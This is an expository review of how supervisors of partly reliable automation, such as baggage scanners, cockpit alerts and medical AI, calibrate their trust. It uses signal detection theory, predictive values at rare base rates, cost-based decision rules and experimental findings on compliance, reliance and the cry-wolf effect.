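# How partly reliable automation can inform its human supervisors, and how their trust is calibrated

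## What supervisors of partly reliable automation do, and what they need to be told

Many automated systems are useful but make enough mistakes that a person has to stay in charge of them. Examples include collision warnings in aircraft, alarms in chemical plants, baggage scanners, and missile defences that classify whatever appears on the radar. Such a system is partly reliable automation, and its supervisor is the person who oversees it and can check it, overrule it or take over from it (many papers write "operator"). Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined this pairing since about 1950, and researchers in human-computer interaction joined them later. Much of their work concerns what the supervisor knows. A supervisor helps only by following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. To tell these cases apart, the supervisor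 needs information about outside events, the system, or both.

This arrangement is usually called supervisory control. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer from the US Army Research Laboratory, traces the theory to Thomas Sheridan's interest in space flight. A signal can take minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so controllers on the ground cannot steer it from moment to moment. Sheridan proposed that they set the goals and leave the details to the computer on board.

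Sheridan listed five jobs that remain with the person. The supervisor plans what the system should achieve, teaches it by entering instructions and settings, monitors it as it runs, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the outcome. These jobs form nested loops. Monitoring mostly leads to more monitoring, intervening usually leads back to teaching through new instructions, and what the supervisor learns goes into the next plan.

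Hawley and colleagues had the Patriot air defence missile system in mind. In both Gulf wars, operators monitored the system while it destroyed ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode. It also misclassified objects it was tracking, which led to what the primer calls an unacceptable number of engagements against friendly forces. Modern threats approach too fast for a return to manual control, so the crews have to get better at supervising.

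### The four stages at which automation can help

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding what to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. At an airport checkpoint, for example, an X-ray machine gathers information about bags, and software interprets it by flagging suspicious ones. If the software also directed an officer to open a bag, it would be choosing an action, and if it pushed the bag onto another belt, it would be carrying one out. The machine can do more or less of the work at any stage. Sheridan's scale has ten levels. At the bottom the computer gives no help, in the middle it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time, and at the top it acts alone, regardless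 of the person.

The stage matters because it determines how far an error travels before someone can stop it. An officer can resolve a wrong flag by spending a minute with an open bag, but a wrong action has already happened by the time the officer notices. A system too unreliable to choose or carry out actions may therefore still be useful for gathering and interpreting information. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes a synthesis by Wickens and Dixon of 20 studies of people working with diagnostic aids. People did better with an aid than without one when it was right more than about 70% of the time, and worse when it was right less often. Reliability accounted for only 41% of the variation between results, so 70% is a rough average across very different tasks and should not serve as a standard for any one of them. The advantage of the early stages also depends on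 the person having the time and evidence to check. An officer with two seconds per bag and no permission to open it will mostly follow the flag.

### Hits, misses and what people do about them

Any detector that sorts cases into two kinds has four possible outcomes. Schuler gives a worked example with 100 cases. It roughly fits the scanner if we suppose that 40 of the 100 bags hold a forbidden item, which is far more than at any real airport.

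| | Forbidden item in the bag | Harmless bag |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner flags the bag | 32 hits | 24 false alarms |
| Scanner stays silent | 8 misses | 36 correct rejections |

The hit rate is the share of forbidden items that the scanner flags, 32 out of 40, or 80%. The correct rejection rate is the share of harmless bags that it leaves alone, 36 out of 60, or 60%. Overall, the scanner is right about 68 bags in 100. The alarm's predictive value is the probability that a flagged bag holds a forbidden item. None of these figures gives the officer that probability, which also depends on the base rate, or how common forbidden items are among all bags.

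Two properties of the scanner produce the numbers in the table. One is its sensitivity, meaning how well it separates harmful bags from harmless ones, and the other is the threshold at which it raises a flag. Detection theory measures sensitivity by a quantity called d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The false alarm rate is 24 out of 60, or 40%, so d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), about 1.1. A detector that guesses has a d′ of 0, and Schuler puts near-perfect detection at 5. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, but doesn't change d′. If the scores of harmful and harmless bags follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that lets the same scanner catch 38 of the 40 forbidden items will also make it flag about 43 of the 60 harmless bags, up from 24.

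Supervisors show compliance when they act on an alarm without checking it, and reliance when they stay with other work, without checking, while the system is silent. Dependence covers both, along with accepting a system's advice in general; recent papers on AI tend to call all of it "reliance", which causes some confusion. Cross-checking is looking at the raw evidence before accepting or rejecting the output. The officer does this by studying the X-ray image or opening the bag; other supervisors might watch a video feed or walk to the machine. Cross-checking removes much of the uncertainty, but it takes time and attention away from everything else.

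Researchers separate compliance from reliance because different errors seem to damage them. In the experiments reviewed in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016), misses reduced reliance because people began to watch the system more often after it failed to raise an alarm. False alarms reduced compliance because people began to verify alarms before responding. But the effects overlapped in a 2007 experiment by Dixon and colleagues, which Schuler describes. It compared no aid, a perfect aid, and two aids that were 60% reliable, one whose errors were all false alarms and one whose errors were all misses. Misses affected only reliance, while false alarms affected both reliance and compliance. People with the aid prone to false alarms even did worse on their other task, tracking a target, than people with no aid.

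### Trust, and how well it fits the system

Such behaviour depends partly on trust, which Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Dependence is a behaviour, and things other than this attitude also affect it, such as workload and the supervisor's confidence in their own skill. Drnec and colleagues cite people who reported high trust in a system but chose to work by hand, and others who reported low trust but still depended on a poor system, particularly under heavy workload. Measuring only trust in an experiment therefore does not establish whether people would follow the system at the right moments.

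Lee and See describe how well trust fits a system in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between the level of trust and what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. An officer who trusts a scanner that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution, even if that level of trust suits one of the scanners. Specificity concerns what the trust attaches to. If a scanner finds knives well and explosives badly, an officer with high functional specificity trusts it on knives and looks harder for explosives, while one with low functional specificity has a single opinion of the whole machine.

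Trust can also be specific about time. It has high temporal specificity if it rises and falls with the system's capability from moment to moment, and low temporal specificity if it reflects only the long run. High temporal specificity is hard to achieve just by watching the system. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* that a decision aid can become less reliable without any alert, and people then have to infer the change from sparse, partly random errors. If a scanner's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the officer will meet on average one extra error in every twenty bags, and will learn of it only if somebody discovers it.

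Lee and See divide the information that could help supervisors calibrate their trust into three kinds. Performance is what the system does and how well it has done it so far. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the present situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for. A track record is information about performance, while an explanation of the scanner's algorithm is information about process. Lee and See argue that trust based on only one of these kinds is fragile. Much of the evidence for this comes from studies of trust between people, and Lee and See discuss how far it applies to machines.

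### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the two ways that dependence on automation goes wrong. Misuse is depending on it too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. To illustrate misuse, Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground, and the crew never intervened. Lee and See's example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse commonly comes from false alarms, which are often numerous because designers set the alarm threshold without considering the base rate of the hazard.

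Disuse and misuse mean little without a standard for how much people should depend on automation. Dzindolet and colleagues, whom Schuler cites, use the accuracy of the person working alone as that standard. Disuse is distrusting automation that is more accurate than the person, and misuse is trusting automation that is less accurate. This test is sensible for choosing between a scanner and an officer, but it helps less with a single bag, where an officer who is worse than the scanner on average may still have seen something the scanner cannot detect.

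The 2025 paper *Transparent systems, opaque results* concludes from research on diagnostic automation that people depend more on a system as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants, so they fall further short of the best use of it. Yet complacency, which means monitoring a system too seldom and performing worse as a result, is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment that *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites, people detected more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand. These findings are compatible because a person can reject good advice too often and also fail to look when the system goes wrong.

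A trusting disposition does not necessarily make people worse at detecting automation failures. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of the failures of a system whose reliability stayed constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say this needs more study.

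### Why monitoring is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the supervisor's difficulties, with examples from process plants and flight decks. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to a person. One of the remaining tasks is monitoring, but even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Another is taking over, which requires skills that fade without practice. Takeovers tend to come when the process is behaving abnormally, so the supervisor needs more skill than usual. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to act quickly has had no such preparation and decides on very little information.

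Bainbridge also called checking the computer's decisions an "impossible task". A company installs the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the person cannot verify its decisions as it makes them. This argument is convincing where the computer's rules are complete and the person has no other evidence. It is less convincing for much partly reliable automation, where the supervisor may have other evidence, such as what the officer can find by opening the bag.

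To intervene well, a supervisor needs what the engineer Mica Endsley called situation awareness. Hawley and colleagues quote a definition with three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A system can supply plenty of information for the first level and very little for the others. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 that had an engine break apart after take-off from Singapore in 2010. For more than 90 minutes the crew worked through alerts about hydraulics, brakes, fuel and electrics. The monitoring system often directed them to repeat actions they had already taken, while a fuel leak made the aircraft increasingly unbalanced. The system's logic could not judge the alerts against the situation as a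 whole. The crew eventually set the alerts aside, asked which systems still worked, and used the answer to make a plan that got the aircraft down safely.

A supervisor can also have too little to do. In the out-of-the-loop problem, people struggle to resume manual control after automation fails because their skills and awareness of the situation have declined while the machine was running. Endsley and Kiris studied this in 1995 by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. After the program failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The researchers thought awareness most likely fell because people had shifted from actively working with information to passively receiving it, and the size of the loss depended heavily on how much control people kept. If they were right, adding information to a screen will not by itself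 restore a supervisor's awareness.

### Two kinds of prior

In probability theory, a prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence at hand. A supervisor has one prior about the event and another about the system. An officer screening bags with a scanner, for example, has an estimate of how many bags in a thousand hold something forbidden (the base rate) and an opinion of how good the scanner is. Seizure statistics would correct the first, and a record of the scanner's hits and false alarms would correct the second.

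People form opinions about a system early and from little evidence. Lee and See trace initial trust to past experience in similar situations, some of it second-hand, including gossip. Drnec and colleagues add general attitudes to automation and first impressions of the design, and they note that people are notoriously poor at judging a system's competence. People can also easily confuse their beliefs about how good the system is with their beliefs about how common the hazard is. An officer who opens forty flagged bags and finds nothing may conclude that the scanner is bad, even though a good scanner would give the same result if forbidden items were rare enough. Laboratory studies seldom reproduce this situation because, as Schuler notes, hazards are usually rare at work and experimenters make them more common. Participants therefore see true alarms more often than they would with the same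 detector on the job.

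## What a warning means when the event is rare

An officer who learns that a scanner catches 95% of forbidden items may assume that a flagged bag is 95% likely to hold one. At an airport the probability is far lower, because so few bags hold anything forbidden. The officer needs to know this probability, called the positive predictive value, when an alarm sounds. The negative predictive value is the probability that an unflagged bag holds nothing forbidden.

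### Bayes' rule for alarms

Let b be the base rate, h the hit rate and c the correct rejection rate. An alarm can come about in two ways. Dangerous bags that the scanner flags make up a share b × h of all bags, and harmless bags that it flags make up a share (1 − b) × (1 − c). The positive predictive value is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

positive predictive value = bh / [bh + (1 − b)(1 − c)]

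The same reasoning for unflagged bags gives:

negative predictive value = (1 − b)c / [(1 − b)c + b(1 − h)]

Both formulas are cases of Bayes' rule for revising a prior probability given evidence. Here the prior is the base rate, and the evidence is whether the alarm sounds.

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of a scanner with a hit rate and a correct rejection rate of 95%, at an airport where 1% of bags hold a threat. When the scanner flags a bag, the probability that it holds a threat is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or about 16%.

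The result is easier to see in counts. Out of 10,000 bags, 100 hold a threat, and the scanner flags 95 of them. The other 9,900 are harmless, but the scanner also flags 495 of those, or 5%. The officer therefore gets 590 alarms, of which 95 are true. Silence is much more reliable, since only 5 of the 9,410 unflagged bags hold a threat.

If only one bag in a thousand holds a threat, the same scanner's alarms are much less likely to be true. Out of 100,000 bags, it flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 4,995 of the harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are true. The table also includes a base rate of 30%, which is closer to the rates used in laboratory experiments.

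| Base rate | Alarms that are true | Unflagged bags that hold a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 89% | 1 in 45 |
| 1% | 16% | 1 in 1,882 |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 1 in 18,982 |

The scanner is right about 95% of bags in every row, so its overall accuracy does not show the difference. At a base rate of 0.1%, a scanner that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time.

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of a threat by h / (1 − c), which is 19 for this scanner whatever the base rate. Odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99, and odds of 1 to 999 become 19 to 999. A better hit rate therefore does little to increase the share of true alarms when threats are rare. Raising it from 95% to 100% in the last row would lift that share only from 1.87% to 1.96%. To make half of the alarms true, the designer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

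The same is true of medical software. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a 2025 meta-analysis, estimates that 50% to 61% of alerts are true when the software reads scans from unselected emergency patients. When it raises no alert, it is right more than 98% of the time in typical emergency departments. Alerts are more often true among high-risk patients, such as those with head injuries, where more than a third have a bleed. A hospital that applied a predictive value from another hospital's trauma unit to its unselected emergency patients would therefore overestimate how often its alerts are true.

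Knowing how often a system is wrong when it gives no warning can also affect how people judge its supervisor afterwards. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which mock jurors considered a case where a radiologist and an AI had both missed a brain bleed. Half sided with the plaintiff. Only a third did among those who also learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong.

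### When an alarm is worth acting on

An alarm that is false 84% of the time sounds like one to ignore, but whether to ignore it depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the alarm is true, C_false the cost of acting on a false alarm, and C_miss the extra cost of ignoring a true one. Acting carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and ignoring carries an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

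p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a threat is 50 times as bad as making a needless search, the officer should search a bag whenever the chance that it holds a threat exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. At a base rate of 1%, the officer should therefore search every bag the scanner flags, even though five searches out of six will find nothing. At a base rate of 0.1%, only 1.87% of alarms are true, which is just under the threshold, so the officer should not search. A slightly higher ratio of harms would reverse that answer, and for a bomb the ratio is surely far higher than 50.

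The rule also applies when the scanner gives no warning. If a miss were 10,000 times as bad as a search, the threshold for searching would be about 0.01%. At a base rate of 1%, about 0.05% of unflagged bags hold a threat, which is above that threshold. The officer should therefore search those bags too, and the scanner would no longer affect the decision.

Sometimes the supervisor has nothing to decide because the alarm is nearly always right. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a control-room operator who receives an alert that a milk container is empty and can start the cleaning process. If the operator also thinks the container is empty, there is a 99.997% probability that it is, and going to look would waste about 750 shekels. With these costs and such a reliable alert, the operator does best to start cleaning every time, even when they suspect that the alert is false.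 The paper measures the operator's responsibility by their own contribution to the choice of action, which in this case is zero.

These calculations allow only two responses, but a supervisor can often cross-check first. Schuler presents a rule by Yang that includes this third option. Suppose an officer can close the checkpoint at once, search the bag first or ignore the alarm. A search always shows whether there is a threat, and the losses are 1 unit for a search, 100 for a needless closure and 5,000 for a missed threat. Searching is then better than ignoring the alarm if the probability of a threat is above 0.02%, and better than closing the checkpoint at once if it is below 99%. Nearly every alarm falls between these limits. If there is no time to search, closing is better than ignoring the alarm when the probability is above about 2%, so time pressure can justify a closure where a search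 would otherwise have been the better choice.

### Three ways to describe the same detector

Designers have to choose which of these figures to give the supervisor. Du and colleagues compared three of them in an experiment with 60 university students. Each participant simulated keeping a swarm of drones level by using a joystick to hold a drifting circle on a crosshair, while also looking for a person in photographs from the drones. The tasks were on separate displays, which took half a second to switch between. An automated detector called out "Danger" when it detected a threat and was otherwise silent. Participants could follow the detector without looking at the photographs, or switch displays to check them.

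In each ten-second trial, participants could earn up to 10 points for tracking and 5 for detection, and they lost points for reporting a threat slowly. They all completed 50 trials with a less reliable detector (d′ of 1.5) and 50 with a more reliable one (d′ of 3). Threats appeared in 30% of trials, but participants had to work out this base rate themselves.

One group learned the detector's overall accuracy, which was 74% for the less reliable detector and 90% for the more reliable one. Another learned the positive and negative predictive values, which were 54% and 92% for the less reliable detector and 78% and 97% for the more reliable one. The last group learned the hit and correct rejection rates, which were 87% and 69% for the less reliable detector and 93% and 89% for the more reliable one. Before starting, participants practised calculating their group's figures from an example until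 they got them right. The figures then stayed on the screen.

In the table below, the first number in each cell is for the less reliable detector and the second for the more reliable one. The score is the average per trial, out of 15.

| Information given | Reliance | Compliance | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84%, 91% | 18%, 48% | 10.97, 12.22 |
| Overall accuracy | 47%, 80% | 32%, 58% | 10.58, 12.15 |
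| Hit and correct rejection rates | 38%, 60% | 33%, 55% | 9.93, 11.38 |

Participants who knew the predictive values relied on the detector much more than the others did when it gave no warning. They and the participants who knew the overall accuracy also scored significantly higher than those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates. They scored higher because of better tracking, since people who did not check the photographs had more time to track with the joystick. Detection accuracy hardly differed between the groups.

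The information had no significant effect on compliance or on trust. Participants rated their trust after every five trials. Average ratings for the less reliable detector ranged only from 53 to 59 out of 100, while reliance ranged from 38% to 84%. Du and colleagues suggest that a single trust question may have been too crude, or that people based their ratings on the detector's performance, which was the same in every group.

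Du and colleagues expected predictive values to work best because they are specific to an alarm or a silence and need no further calculation. Overall accuracy also needs no calculation, but it doesn't distinguish alarms from silences. Hit and correct rejection rates have to be combined with the base rate, which participants weren't given. A correct rejection rate of 69% also makes silence sound untrustworthy, although that detector was right 92% of the time when it stayed silent. Some participants may have read the 69% as the chance that a silence was correct. That can't be the whole explanation, because with the better detector, a correct rejection rate of 89% and an overall accuracy of 90% led to quite different levels of reliance.

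### Should responses match the predictive value?

Du and colleagues call predictive values the "gold standard" for behaviour. On this view, if silence is right 92% of the time, people should rely on it 92% of the time and check the other 8%. They apply the same rule to the airport, where the officer would check only 16 of every 100 flagged bags, though they say this does not account for costs.

The officer doesn't know which 16 bags hold the threats. An officer who chose 16 at random would find two or three of the threats and let the other 13 or so through. Psychologists call this probability matching, and it is usually worse than giving the best response every time. Under the cost rule, the officer should respond the same way to all alarms that look alike and carry the same costs.

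Schuler's figures can be used to test the benchmark of Du and colleagues in terms of points scored. In a later experiment on the same simulator, 125 people scored an average of 3.97 fewer tracking points on trials where they checked the photographs. Relying on a silence that is right 92% of the time earns an average of 4.6 out of 5 detection points, so checking can add at most 0.4. Participants should therefore have relied on every silence. By this standard, the group with predictive values still did best, but its reliance of 84% was 16 percentage points below the ideal, compared with 8 under the benchmark of Du and colleagues.

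It is harder to judge whether people should check alarms. When an alarm is right 54% of the time, reporting a threat without looking earns about 2.7 points, and checking can add up to 2.3. That is less than the 3.97 points lost by checking, so Schuler's rule is to report a threat on every alarm with a predictive value above 50% and to ignore every alarm below it. But the 3.97 comes from comparing trials on which people chose to check with trials on which they chose not to, so it is too high if poor trackers checked more often. If checking lost half as many points, it would have been worthwhile when the less reliable detector gave an alarm, but still not when it was silent. Low compliance in the experiment was therefore not clearly a mistake, although some participants said that they looked at the photographs because the tracking was boring.

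Group averages can also make consistent people look as if they were matching. When Schuler reanalysed the data, 14 of the 20 people who knew the less reliable detector's predictive values relied on at least 90% of its silences in the second half of the block. This group's average of 84% came mostly from people who nearly always relied on the silences and a few who often checked. Only 2 of the 20 people who knew the detector's overall accuracy, and 5 of the 20 who knew its hit and correct rejection rates, relied on its silences that often.

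The original experiment had no group without information, so it could not show whether giving people predictive values helps. Schuler tested this with 78 people, using a detector whose alarms were right 67% of the time and whose silences were right 75% of the time. One group received these values as percentages, another as frequencies, and a third received nothing. Total scores did not differ significantly. The informed groups settled into a pattern sooner, but the third group could learn from the result of each trial, which everyone saw. Supervisors who seldom find out whether an alarm was true would have more to gain from the figures.

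### Why people misjudge alarms, and how counts help

Psychologists have two common explanations for why people find Bayes' rule hard. Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common the event is. The inverse fallacy means confusing the probability of an alarm given a threat with the probability of a threat given an alarm. An officer who takes a 95% hit rate to mean that 95% of alarms are true could be making either mistake.

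Professional experience does not remove the problem. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (Branch, Williams and colleagues, 2022) tested 28 radiologists on a hypothetical computer-aided detection system for breast cancer. The radiologists saw the base rate, the hit rate, the false alarm rate and the system's verdict, but no mammogram, and estimated the probability of cancer. On average, their estimates were 30 percentage points too high. Changing the base rate from 0.5% to 5% had no significant effect on their estimates. With a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, that change increases the probability of cancer after a positive result from about 9% to 50%.

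Even so, neither base-rate neglect nor the inverse fallacy fully explained the answers. The radiologists also overestimated the risk after a negative result from a system with a 100% hit rate, even though such a result means the probability of cancer is zero. Some of the combinations were unrealistic, with false alarm rates as high as 95%, and radiologists at work can also examine the image, so the experiment is better evidence about how they combine the figures than about how they diagnose patients.

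One remedy is to replace the probabilities with natural frequencies, which are whole-number counts of cases from a single group. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives a standard breast screening example. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those have a positive mammogram. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 also have a positive mammogram. The reader only has to see that 80 of the 1,030 positive results are true positives, which is about 7.8%. The counts already include the base rate, so the reader doesn't have to remember to apply it separately.

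The benefit of natural frequencies is well established, though its size varies. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students answered correctly 7% of the time with probabilities and 45% of the time with natural frequencies. For the managers in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, the figures were about 20% and 39%. McDowell and Jacobs (2016) conducted a meta-analysis of twenty years of such research, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* On average, 4% of answers were correct with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, according to Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), who cite the meta-analysis in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*.

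Even with counts, about three people in four get the answer wrong. Weber and colleagues found that many of these people had turned the counts back into probabilities and then made mistakes in the calculation. Branch and colleagues gave their radiologists the rates both as decimals and as counts such as 5 in 1,000. Separate counts for each rate may not help much if the reader still has to combine them.

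Natural frequencies also take time to use. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 42% of answers were correct when people read natural frequencies in a text and 60% when they saw them in a tree diagram, but the median time for an answer was more than four and a half minutes with the text and almost three minutes with the tree. These formats may be useful in training or when a manager is deciding whether to buy a detector, but a supervisor with ten seconds to respond can't use them to work out a predictive value. Someone else should calculate it beforehand and give the supervisor the result, for example that about 16 of every 100 alarms are true. This may also be why the frequency format made no difference to the scores in Schuler's test, where the predictive values were already worked out and there was little left to simplify.

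### When almost nothing happens

Threats appeared in 30% of trials in Du and colleagues' study and in 10% to 50% for Schuler's groups, far more often than an airport officer would meet them. Du and colleagues expect predictive values to help more at lower base rates, because the detector would be silent most of the time and people would save more by leaving it alone. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and it would be hard to test with the same method. At a base rate of 0.1%, a session of 100 trials would usually contain no threat, and a participant would need about 58 hours of ten-second trials to get 20 true alarms from the 95% scanner.

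People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. The calculations above assume that a check always reveals the truth, and that assumption becomes less safe as threats become rarer. An alarm marks out a group of bags in which 16% hold a threat, but it is unclear how far this restores the officer's vigilance.

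Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, came somewhat closer to realistic conditions. About 150 people without medical training looked for cancers in mammograms, 10% of which contained one. A computer gave 110 alerts, of which 20 (18%) were right, but participants did not know how accurate it was. They missed more cancers when the computer had not raised an alert and gave more false alarms when it had, which Patterson and Kunar call over-reliance. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a cancer was present in 18% of the images with an alert and about 5% of the others, so people should have needed less evidence to report one after an alert. They also did not follow the alerts blindly, since they reported cancer in about 16% of images while the computer flagged 37%. Patterson and Kunar say that lower, more realistic base rates still need testing.

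It is also unclear how people respond when they learn that almost all alarms are false. In Schuler's 125-person experiment, participants whose alarms were right 18% of the time ignored 8% of them without looking in the first quarter of the session and 36% in the last. Nobody had told them the predictive value, but they had learned it from the results. Ignoring these alarms was the best policy under the experiment's scoring. An airport officer might develop the same habit with alarms that are right 16% of the time, which would be a serious mistake. Stating the predictive value together with the consequences of a miss might prevent this, but none of these experiments tested it.

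*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports a study in which researchers added cases to the normal work of a 14-radiologist practice, raising the share of patients with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. None of the radiologists reported noticing an added case. They missed more cancers there than six of them did when reading a laboratory set in which cancer was common. A similar study could tell some supervisors the predictive value of their alarms and others both that value and the costs, then compare how many of the inserted threats each group found.

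## Yes-or-no alarms and graded alarms

Most alarms have only two states. The scanner either flags a bag or does not, and its designer decides beforehand how suspicious a bag must look to be flagged. That decision determines how many alarms the officer gets and how many of them are true. A graded alarm has several levels, each representing a different probability that the event is real, so it leaves part of the decision to the officer.

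### Where designers put the threshold

The scanner's software gives every bag a score. The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more common that score is among dangerous bags than among harmless ones. Multiplying this ratio by the prior odds of a threat gives the odds for the bag in question, so the cost rule for acting on an alarm can be turned into a rule for raising one. If b is the base rate, the scanner should flag a bag when

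likelihood ratio > [(1 − b) / b] × [C_false / C_miss]

If 1% of bags hold a threat and a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless search, the threshold is 99/50, or about 2. If only 0.1% of bags hold a threat, the threshold rises to about 20. The rule assumes that the officer acts on every alarm and on nothing else.

Designers who can't quantify the harm from misses and false alarms can use the Neyman–Pearson method instead. They decide what false alarm rate people will tolerate, then catch as many real events as that rate allows. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) applies the method to a system that listens for road hazards hidden from view. Because the system makes many judgments an hour, each on a short stretch of sound, a false alarm rate of 1% produced 58 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving, and a rate of 5% produced 262. These figures are rough, since the recordings contained only about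 six minutes without a hazard, and 58 an hour amounts to six actual alarms. A driver would still care much more about the number per hour than about the percentage.

Most designers set the alarm threshold low. *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays* (Clark and Bustamante, 2008) calls this a "fail-safe approach". Designers accept the extra false alarms because they assume, often correctly, that a miss does more harm than they do.

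An experiment with pilots gives some support for low alert thresholds. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots use a joystick to hold a cursor on a target while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three nautical miles. An alert that was right about 75% of the time helped them. For twelve pilots it made as many misses as false alarms, and for another twelve it made four false alarms for every miss. The pilots with more false alarms were much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic (a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89). They also tracked the target more accurately, probably because they could ignore the traffic display while the alert was silent.

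Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large gain in detection. The groups contained different people, and the second alert was slightly more sensitive. Pilots with more false alarms also took about a second longer to respond when tracking was easy, which gave each conflict more time to become obvious. About 70% of these pilots' alerts were true, and Wickens and Colcombe warn against assuming the same benefit where most alerts are false, as may happen in some conflict-warning systems for air traffic controllers.

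### The cry-wolf effect

People who hear many false alarms start to respond slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after a 1984 book by Breznitz. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) cites experiments from the 1990s in which people responded more slowly to alarms, or ignored them completely, when fewer than half were true. Most people in such experiments answer some alarms and ignore others. In one experiment that Schuler describes, just under 10% of people either ignored every alarm from a system that was right 25% of the time or answered every alarm from one that was right 75% of the time.

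Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in a systematic review of alerts in clinical software, define alert fatigue as the dismissal of alerts because they are excessive or irrelevant. But a doctor is right to dismiss an irrelevant alert, so a high dismissal rate could mean tired doctors, poor alerts or both. The danger is that people who get used to dismissing alarms will also dismiss ones that need a response. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) raises this possibility for air traffic control. If a conflict alert is often false and sounds the same as alerts for other hazards, controllers might disregard all of them.

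How people respond to an alarm depends largely on whether they can check it. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant, with alarms that were right between 10% and 90% of the time. When participants had no way to check, many ignored the less reliable alarms. When they could check the evidence, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. But when the researchers made the participants' other task more demanding, they went back to ignoring alarms. Supervisors may therefore need more time to check alarms rather than more trust in them.

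It is also unclear whether false alarms do more harm than misses. In a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey, people complied about a quarter less when the share of true alarms fell from 90% to 70%. Their reliance fell by a similar amount when the share of correct silences fell only from 98% to 93%, so they were far more sensitive to misses. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a Flinders University thesis, found no evidence that false alarms hurt people's performance more than misses did in a simulated baggage-screening study with an aid that was right 95% of the time. But the aid made so few errors that the cry-wolf effect had little chance to develop.

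### How responses change with predictive value

Schuler pooled the results of 22 articles, published between 1996 and 2021, in which people used an imperfect yes-or-no aid while doing another task. He separated compliance and reliance from cross-checking, though many studies mix them together. The slopes below show how much each behaviour changed, in percentage points, for every ten-point rise in the predictive value of the alarm or the silence.

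| Behaviour | Average rate | Change per ten points | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with alarms | 44% | +7.4 | 12 |
| Cross-checking of alarms | 59% | −5.2 | 3 |
| Reliance on silence | 60% | +8.9 | 9 |
| Cross-checking of silence | 35% | −9.0 | 2 |

On average, then, people change their behavior gradually as predictive value changes. The slopes for compliance and reliance did not differ significantly. The slope for cross-checking was steeper during silence than during alarms, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08) and was based on very few articles.

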